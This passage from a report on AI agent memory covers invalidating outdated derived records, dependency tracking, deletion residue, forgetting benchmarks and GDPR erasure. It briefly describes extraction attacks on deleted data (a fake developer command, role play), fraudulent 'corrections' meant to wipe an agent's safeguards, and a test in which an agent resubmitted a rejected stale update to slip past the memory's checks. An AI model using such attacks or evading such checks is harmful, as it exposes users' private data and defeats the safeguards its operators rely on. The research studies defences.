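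On 150 test cases, this gave a correct new answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a model judged what to repair. It also preserved all unaffected memories. But the original failure recurred more often when the agent used the repaired memory again, in 26.6% of cases compared with 12.1% after the model's broader repairs. The check for a second reason is also lenient. For example, if a travel plan sets a destination and a budget, one good source for the destination is enough to keep both.

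### Noticing a change and finding the new value

A system that correctly withdraws the budget forecast still needs a new one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measure these steps separately. They simulate a year of a person's emails, meetings and tasks, from which a model derives facts such as who the person's important contacts are. Then they change a record, delete one or change the definition of "important". Accuracy on the facts that should now be different is

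accuracy = (1 − m) × r + m × a

where m is the share of changes the memory missed, r is the share of newly derived values that are right, and a is the accuracy of what the memory returned when it missed a change.

After a definition changed, a memory that never invalidated anything (m = 1) gave the right value for 7.5% of the facts that depended on that definition. A memory that noticed nearly every change (m close to 0) and had Qwen3.5-9B recompute the values was right for 6.7%. A test of final answers alone would not show whether a memory had kept outdated values or recomputed them incorrectly.

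The four open-weight models, with 8 to 20 billion parameters, derived at most 25% of such values correctly, while fixed code derived at least 91% correctly. Programs the models wrote closed much of the gap. Without a program, Claude Sonnet 5.5 derived 91.8% of the values correctly when it received every relevant record, but only 50.0% when it received a selection.

For Brandt, the company could replace "unreliable" with a calculation, such as the share of orders delivered on time over the past year, excluding delays with a known outside cause. Once someone marked the three March orders as affected by the strike, the program would return "no usable deliveries", so it couldn't count the strike as evidence that Brandt is punctual.

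### Withdrawing first, rebuilding afterwards

While a system works out new values, the agent may still use the old ones. MemoRepair prevents this by first withdrawing every affected record. It then builds replacements from sources that are still valid. Each replacement becomes available only if it passes validation and everything it depends on has also been repaired. The record "Avoid Brandt for urgent orders" would disappear temporarily and could return with the notice period as its reason.

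Rebuilding everything takes time and model calls, so the system chooses the set of records that maximises

sum of (value − λ × cost)

under the condition that it can't choose a record without the repaired records it depends on. The weight λ sets how much cost matters. Suppose λ is 0.3, the rule about urgent orders has a value of 1 and a cost of 5, and the forecast has a value of 4 and a cost of 2. The rule alone isn't worth rebuilding, at 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But the forecast needs the rule and adds 4 − 0.6 = 3.4, so rebuilding both is worth 2.9.

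In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, this reduced the share of invalidated records still available from at least 69.8% to zero. The initial withdrawal guarantees zero when the links are complete. The selection recovered more than 90% of what a full rebuild would have, at 57% to 76% of the cost. But even a full rebuild restored fewer than half of the records it might have repaired, so withdrawing records this way can leave an agent with much less memory. The paper's task score is based on which records were available, so it doesn't directly show that agents did better work.

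*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that share a memory. The system treats each new record as tentative and doesn't let it influence important actions until it passes checks on its evidence, dates, conflicts and dependencies. If the system later withdraws a record, it permanently revokes the beliefs derived from that record and quarantines summaries and profiles until it can rebuild them. It revokes a derived belief even if there is a second reason to hold it, so the agent would have to write that belief again.

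MemTX succeeded on 92.2% of 90 test cases with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 81.1% for the best alternative. With the stronger GPT-5.5, it scored 75.6% and another system scored 77.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. In 24 further episodes about refunds, however, MemTX caused no harmful action with any model, while that other system caused harm in a quarter of them with GPT-5.5. Overlapping groups of researchers developed PACMI, Tether, MemTX and the repair method that looks for a second reason, and they also designed the main tests, so the results don't independently confirm each other.

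### Missing links and links that are too broad

Each of these methods can only follow links that the system has recorded. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected records stayed available, and removing 5% raised that to 61.8%. One lost link can hide everything further along the chain, which probably explains much of the increase.

Copying creates gaps that are harder to find. In one group of MemTX tests, an agent copied private information into a shared summary without declaring where it came from. Every method failed all of these cases with every model, because the software had no link to inspect. The purchasing agent could create the same kind of gap by writing "prefer the other supplier" in a planning document without mentioning the verdict on Brandt.

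A system that records more links than it needs will invalidate too much. Xu and colleagues compared two rules. The first rechecked a fact whenever anything new arrived in the same source, such as the calendar. It missed almost no changes but invalidated over 99% of the facts that hadn't changed. The second rechecked a fact only when a record the model had cited for it changed. It missed 16.9% of changes after records were edited and 32.4% after definitions changed. Most of these misses involved new records that the model couldn't have cited earlier. For example, if a supplier rating cites the three March logs, a delivery in October won't trigger a recheck.

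How many links to record depends on how much work a recheck takes. In the tests of Tether, adding 20% false links left safety unchanged but doubled the rechecks of unaffected products, from 0.15 to 0.30 per product. Removing 20% of the true links raised unsafe publications from 0.3% to 21.2%. When a recheck is quick, recording too many links is better than recording too few. A company that has to phone a shipping firm for each recheck will want fewer links.

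### Records that support each other

The September note "chose another supplier because Brandt is unreliable" is based on the March verdict. Suppose that in October the agent reread the note and added it as a second reason for the verdict. When the strike removes the first reason, a program that checks only whether each memory still has a reason will wrongly keep both, because the verdict and the note now support each other.

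Doyle's program avoids this by rejecting circular support. When a justification fails, the program stops relying on all the beliefs that might be affected, then restores only those it can justify from outside the circle. Similarly, the method by Wang, Yu and colleagues doesn't let one suspect record count as support for another. MemoRepair leaves records withdrawn if each needs the other's repaired version first. These safeguards work only if the system recorded that the October reason came from the September note.

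### When the correction is wrong

The shipping company might have confused Brandt with another customer, whose goods came through a different port. A correction is a report, so its source needs the same checks as the source of any other record, even if the person who asked for the correction had the right to do so. A false correction can do more damage than an ordinary false record because it can withdraw many records at once. For example, a fraudster could try to "correct" the lesson that the agent should phone suppliers about new bank details.

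AGM revision doesn't protect against this problem here, because one of its basic rules is that the agent always accepts the new information. A rule of always choosing the newest statement has a similar weakness. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) discusses a test built on such a rule and points out that the newest statement is the right choice only if the system extracted the statements accurately.

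MemTX compares the authority of conflicting sources and, if different sources have equal authority, refers the conflict to a person. It also rejects an outdated update that arrives after a newer one. But in some tests, the agent resubmitted the rejected update in a new transaction. The system then no longer detected that the update was late and compared only the sources, so the old value could replace the newer one.

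A retraction should therefore be reversible. If the agent learns that the strike report was wrong, Doyle's program can restore the verdict, the rule and the forecast because it kept their justifications. A store that overwrote the verdict could not restore it. AGM theory has a similar and much disputed principle called recovery, under which an agent that gives up a belief and then accepts it again should regain everything it lost.

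### Actions already taken

Repairing a memory doesn't undo what the agent did because of it. When MemTX withdraws a record, it logs a reversal for any resulting action that it classes as reversible, and lists the others as "leaked" effects that someone must deal with. It tries to prevent leaked effects by checking for unfinished changes to the memory before an irreversible action, such as a refund or an email. For tasks in its highest risk class, it also requires at least one record that has passed all its checks, but that record need not be related to the action.

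This wouldn't have stopped the refusal sent to Brandt in September. By then the verdict was six months old and no longer tentative, and the memory store had no record of the strike. With complete links, the company could at least list every comparison that used the verdict, tell Brandt about the mistake and ask her for a new quote. It should keep the September log, because the company did choose another supplier and someone may need to know why. Correcting the memory can't recover the deliveries Brandt would have made if the company had kept ordering from her.

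## Deliberate forgetting and what deletion leaves behind

After the correction, the company still has the withdrawn verdict on Brandt, the September log and everything else the agent has stored about her. Whether it should get rid of any of this depends on why it wants to forget:

| Reason | Example | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Old order confirmations crowd out useful records | The agent stops retrieving them |
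| Accuracy | The verdict on Brandt had no good basis | The agent stops relying on it, though a history may remain |
| Privacy | A colleague told the agent about Brandt's surgery | Nobody can recover the information |
| Fresh judgement | Brandt sends a new quote | The agent doesn't see its earlier verdict while it decides |

Of these reasons, only privacy requires the company to remove the content from storage.

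### Eviction, decay and ordered deletion

Eviction removes material when space runs out. An eviction rule must choose what to keep before anyone knows what the agent will need, whereas a search starts from a question. *Learning What Not to Forget* (2026) describes a small trained scorer that estimates how likely each piece of an agent's task history is to be worth keeping. The system keeps the highest-scoring pieces word for word. With limited space, its success rate was 41.1%, or 93% of the rate with the full history. A scorer like this selects for usefulness, so it could well keep a private detail or a false verdict that helps with the task.

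Decay lowers a record's weight gradually. *MemoryBank* (2023), an early design for AI companions, took its formula from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who measured how quickly people forget:

R = exp(−t/S)

R is the fraction retained, t is the time since the last recall, and S is the strength of the memory. Recalling a record makes it last longer. This decay was meant to make a companion seem more natural, not to remove errors or protect anyone's privacy. The more recent *FadeMem* reports that its version of decay cut storage by 45%.

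Suppose, using invented numbers, that the verdict on Brandt starts with a strength of 7 days, and each retrieval adds 7 days and restarts the clock. If the agent retrieves it every week for ten weeks, its strength reaches 77 days, and a week later R is exp(−7/77), or 91%. A note about the port strike, stored on the same day but never retrieved because it doesn't mention Brandt, would by then be at exp(−77/7), or about 0.002%, so the false verdict would outlast the fact that refutes it.

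A faded record may also still be on disk, where a different search, an export or an intruder could expose it. The same is true of records that a system hides because they are out of date. Deng and Sinchaisri take replaced values out of the search index, which helps accuracy, but keep them in storage as history. In their main test, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value, compared with 70.3% when the store didn't link new values to old ones.

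Ordered deletion removes particular content when a user, an administrator or a retention rule requires it. It is the only one of these methods that targets a specific fact, and it works only if the system finds every place where that fact is stored.

### Where one remark ends up

Suppose a warehouse colleague emailed the agent in August that Brandt was having surgery and would be slow to reply. Brandt finds out and asks the company to erase this. By then the remark may be in eight places:

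| Place | What it contains | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw log | The email and the agent's session | Delete the passage, and the original in the mail system |
| Extracted fact | "Brandt has surgery in September" | Delete the record |
| Summary | A supplier profile that mentions her health | Rewrite the profile without it |
| Embedding | Numbers computed from each of these texts | Delete them, and recompute those for edited texts |
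| Cache | Recent search results and prompts | Clear it |
| Backup | Last night's copy of the whole store | Let it expire, and repeat the deletion after any restoration |
| Another agent's memory | A copy sent to a sister company | Ask for deletion and for confirmation |
| Trained model | Weights adjusted on old logs | Retrain the model or try to remove the information |

Embeddings belong on the list because software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from its embedding. The supplier profile also contains delivery times and prices, and *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) warns that deleting everything derived from a source can destroy records that also depend on other sources. The company should therefore rebuild the profile from the remaining sources, which requires the dependency links described in the previous section.

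A trained model has no entry to delete, so machine unlearning adjusts its weights to remove particular training data without retraining it from the start. In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested three unlearning methods on two small open-weight models that had learned facts about invented authors. After unlearning, the models made up answers instead of declining. In Brandt's case, that could replace a true statement about her health with a false one. Not training on such logs is easier. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company doesn't train on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in.

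### Workday's study of deletion

Chen, Zhang and colleagues at the software company Workday measured what remains when a system deletes only the original text. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, they planted random codes such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829" in conversations from LongMemEval. A model could not have learned these codes in training, so if it repeated one, the code must have come from memory.

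The memory system used an ordinary similarity search and stored either the user's exact words, a list of key facts or a one-sentence summary. The researchers deleted the code, then tried to extract it by asking for it directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and issuing a fake developer command.

Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of planted codes that the agent still reveals after deletion. They calculate it separately for raw text and for derived text and report the higher of the two. The table gives the score for Gemma 3 12B as a percentage:

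| What the system deleted | Exact words stored | Key facts stored | One-sentence summaries stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79 | 21 | 19 |
| Raw text only | 0 | 21 | 19 |
| Raw text, with summaries rewritten from the cleaned text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The code in raw and derived text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The code, with a redaction mark in its place | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In most of the other 79% of cases, the key-fact list had left out the code before anyone asked for its deletion, so those cases don't show that deletion worked. Where a derived record did contain the code, deleting the raw text made no measurable difference. The results for GPT-4o-mini were almost the same, at 20% without deletion and 22% after the raw text was deleted.

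The deletion test covered only 50 conversations and counted only exact copies of the code. A real fact is harder to remove because a summary can reword it, for example by changing "surgery" to "hospital stay". The researchers also found that summarising mainly drops codes and other exact strings, while facts that a model can paraphrase tend to survive. They didn't test whether anything remained in embeddings or caches, so the zeros apply only to what the agent revealed from stored text.

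### Benchmarks of forgetting

Workday's program could identify exactly what to delete, but users more often ask for deletions in conversation. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 135 such requests in 50 invented conversations. Some requests concerned a single fact, and others a whole subject or period. Each conversation had a second version without the requests, so a system earned no credit for "forgetting" something it had never stored.

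The table shows the percentage of correct results with GPT-5.6 Luna. An attack is a question designed to extract the deleted fact, for example through role play.

| System | Remembered the fact without a request | Forgot it on request | Kept unrelated facts | Resisted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 89.7 | 8.5 | 80.0 | 4.7 |
| LightMem | 92.9 | 17.9 | 88.0 | 18.0 |
| A-MEM | 80.4 | 33.0 | 59.3 | 24.7 |
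| LangMem | 50.4 | 37.9 | 20.0 | 25.6 |
| Whole conversation in the prompt | 84.4 | 26.8 | 73.3 | 27.6 |

No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%) with any model. This measure is very strict, because a request passes only if the system answers every question about it correctly, resists every attack and keeps the unrelated facts. A system that got each of ten such questions right 90% of the time would pass only about 35% of requests. The separate scores in the table are more informative, but they are also poor.

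Several of these systems cannot act on a request to forget something when it is made in conversation. A basic search store saves "please forget my address" as one more message. LangMem deleted records, but it also removed facts that nobody had asked it to forget, such as the user's street address. Its results depend heavily on the choice of model. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it forgot 40.6% of the facts it was asked to forget and kept 74.0% of the unrelated ones.

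Deletion works much better when software calls the delete function directly. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tested this with ForgetEval, a set of 1,000 routine cases and 385 difficult ones. Two simple stores passed more than 99% of the routine cases and Mem0 passed 88.8%, while MemPalace, which keeps everything by design, passed none. On the difficult cases, the two simple stores and Mem0 passed between 63% and 68%. For instance, they had trouble deleting one customer's records without touching those of another with a similar email address. Having a language model select the records to delete raised the pass rate to 92% or 93%.

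Yang built one of the stores he tested, and a language model drafted most of the difficult cases. The improvement was smaller, at 12 to 18 percentage points, on 77 cases that outsiders wrote. A case also passes if the deleted text is missing from the top ten search results, so a store could pass by hiding the record without deleting it.

*MemCut* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between hiding and deleting information. In one of its 456 invented secrets, a company has hired a firm owned by its chief financial officer's wife. Even after the user deletes the message that says so, the secret can still be worked out from a contract that names the firm, a filing that names its owner, and other messages that show whom she is married to.

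The researchers asked a multiple-choice question about each secret in two ways. First the assistant used its own search, and then the same model was given every surviving record relevant to the secret. In a store that kept each message verbatim, the assistant still answered 57–60% of the questions correctly after the message containing the secret was deleted, and the model given the surviving records answered 96–99%. After a model chose ten more messages to delete, the rates fell to 8–11% and 41–46%, so a test of the assistant alone would suggest that the secret was nearly gone.

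Ten deletions were more than enough, since removing the right five messages or fewer would have protected any of the secrets. But the model could choose only from the 20 messages that the search found, and the search missed about half of the evidence because it didn't resemble the request. The researchers deliberately gave each secret about eight supporting messages, so the test doesn't show how often real memories contain such evidence. Brandt's surgery might leave some, for example if the agent had ordered flowers for her hospital room.

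### OpenAI's deletion periods

A user who wants ChatGPT to forget something has to delete it in several places. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* lists the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

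A deleted chat disappears from view immediately. OpenAI permanently deletes it within 30 days, unless legal exceptions apply or OpenAI has removed the link to the user's identity, according to its *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives the same period for files in a deleted project, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. For companies that build their own agents on its models, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days by default. Deleting data at OpenAI wouldn't delete these companies' own logs and backups.

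Asking an assistant in the chat to forget something does not replace these steps. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) shows ChatGPT and Copilot repeating facts that a user had asked them to forget. Gemini retained a fact after the messages that mentioned it were deleted, because later replies still contained hints of it. These are single examples, which Ohrimenko reported to the companies, and they don't show how often this happens.

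### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay", but only on certain grounds. The main ones are that the company no longer needs the data, the person has withdrawn the consent its use depended on, the person has successfully objected to its use, or the company processed the data unlawfully.

Brandt has a strong case for having the surgery deleted from the company's records. The GDPR gives health data special protection, and a supplier's surgery would hardly fit any of the purposes for which a purchasing company may store such data. She could also argue that the company no longer needs the verdict, having withdrawn it. If the company claimed a legitimate interest in keeping the verdict, she could object, and the company would have to show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests.

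The article has exceptions for freedom of expression, legal duties and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The two that matter here let the company keep invoices that tax law requires it to retain and records that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. The article has no general exception for backups or for data that is hard to find.

### Erasing a record and keeping evidence of a mistake

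If the company erases everything about Brandt, it also erases the proof that it turned her down for a bad reason. She might need that proof, and Article 18 lets her ask the company to keep data that she needs for a legal claim. The company might also want the history to find out whether its agent has misjudged other suppliers in the same way.

A single decision for the whole file would be wrong, because the records serve different purposes:

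| Record | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The remark about surgery | Delete it everywhere | The company has no need for it |
| The invoices from March | Keep them for the legal period | Tax law requires it |
| The withdrawn verdict and the September log | Move them out of the agent's reach, with a deletion date | They show why Brandt lost the order |
| "Check why deliveries were late before judging a supplier" | Keep it in the agent's memory | It contains nothing about Brandt |

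Without a deletion date, a company could keep everything forever because a lawsuit is always possible. The company could set the date to when Brandt can no longer bring a claim. Removing her name would not be enough to keep the log longer, because anyone in the purchasing team would recognise "a packaging importer with three late orders in March", so the log would still be personal data.

The two aims do conflict if the September log lists the surgery as a reason for rejecting Brandt, because the private detail is then evidence of how the company treated her. The company should ask her whether she wants it erased or kept with restricted access, since the right to erasure exists for her benefit.

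### Markers that block relearning

After a complete deletion, the agent could learn about the surgery again from another email, the sister company's copy or a restored backup. A marker can prevent this by telling the system what not to store. However, the marker may reveal the information it is meant to protect:

| Marker | What it blocks | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not store that Brandt had surgery" | The fact in any wording | The fact itself |
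| "Do not store health information about Brandt" | All details of her health | That there was probably something to delete |
| "Do not store health information about suppliers" | The same details for every supplier | Nothing about Brandt |
| A hash of the deleted sentence | Exact copies only | Whether a guess at the sentence is right |

A hash is a short code computed from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and nobody can calculate the text directly from the code. But someone who suspects that the text mentions surgery can hash a few likely sentences and look for a match. Computing the hash with a secret key, stored separately, makes such guessing much harder. A paraphrase still produces a different hash, so hashes suit account numbers better than remarks.

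The first marker in the table can be worse than having no marker. Ohrimenko tested a system that kept the whole conversation, including the requests to forget. With GPT-5 nano, it answered 89% of questions on 40 facts correctly before the requests and 95% afterwards. She suggests the score rose because the requests repeated the facts and brought them closer to the questions. Her own system doesn't store deletion requests, and she advises anyone who stores them to mark them so that they never enter a prompt.

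A redaction mark inside the text worked as well as removal in Workday's test, but it only covers old copies. A marker that blocks new copies must still allow legitimate updates, since a person who deletes an old address usually wants the agent to store the new one. In the surgery example, the general rule about suppliers' health is the best choice, because the company had no reason to store such information about anyone.

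The verdict on Brandt needs the opposite treatment, because if the company deleted both the verdict and the news of the strike, the agent could reread the March logs and again conclude that she is unreliable. The best protection is to attach the note "a port strike delayed these orders" to the logs. The note isn't secret, and it gives the agent a reason not to repeat the mistake.

### Judging again without the earlier verdict

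An agent can also set a verdict aside for one decision without deleting it. Xie and colleagues mention the "competency trap" from research on organisations, in which people who remember past success later fail because they keep doing what once worked. In the puzzle experiment described at the start, hiding earlier lessons improved the new ones, which gives some support for hiding old conclusions.

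A fresh judgement makes the most sense when the old verdict is based on little evidence, when it has kept the agent from gathering more, or when someone disputes it and much depends on the answer. All three conditions apply to Brandt. A fresh judgement makes no sense for an allergy or an instruction from the head of purchasing, because the agent isn't supposed to form its own opinion on those. A warning about fraud should also stay visible until a person has reviewed it.

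The agent should still see the March logs and the report of the strike, but not the verdict or the September note. Once the agent has written down its new judgement and its reasons, it can compare them with the old verdict. OpenAI's *Temporary Chat FAQ* describes a simpler option for individual users, a chat without personalisation that creates no memories, but this also hides useful facts.

A company could also check how much a memory affects decisions by running the same task with and without it. Lee and colleagues did this for the failures they examined, using a model to find the first step where the two runs diverged. If the agent rejects Brandt's quote only when it has the verdict, someone should review the verdict before Brandt gets an answer.

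A new judgement that agrees with the old one adds little, because both rest on the same logs. If the agent concludes that three deliveries are too few to judge Brandt by, the company could place a small, non-urgent order with her and see when it arrives.
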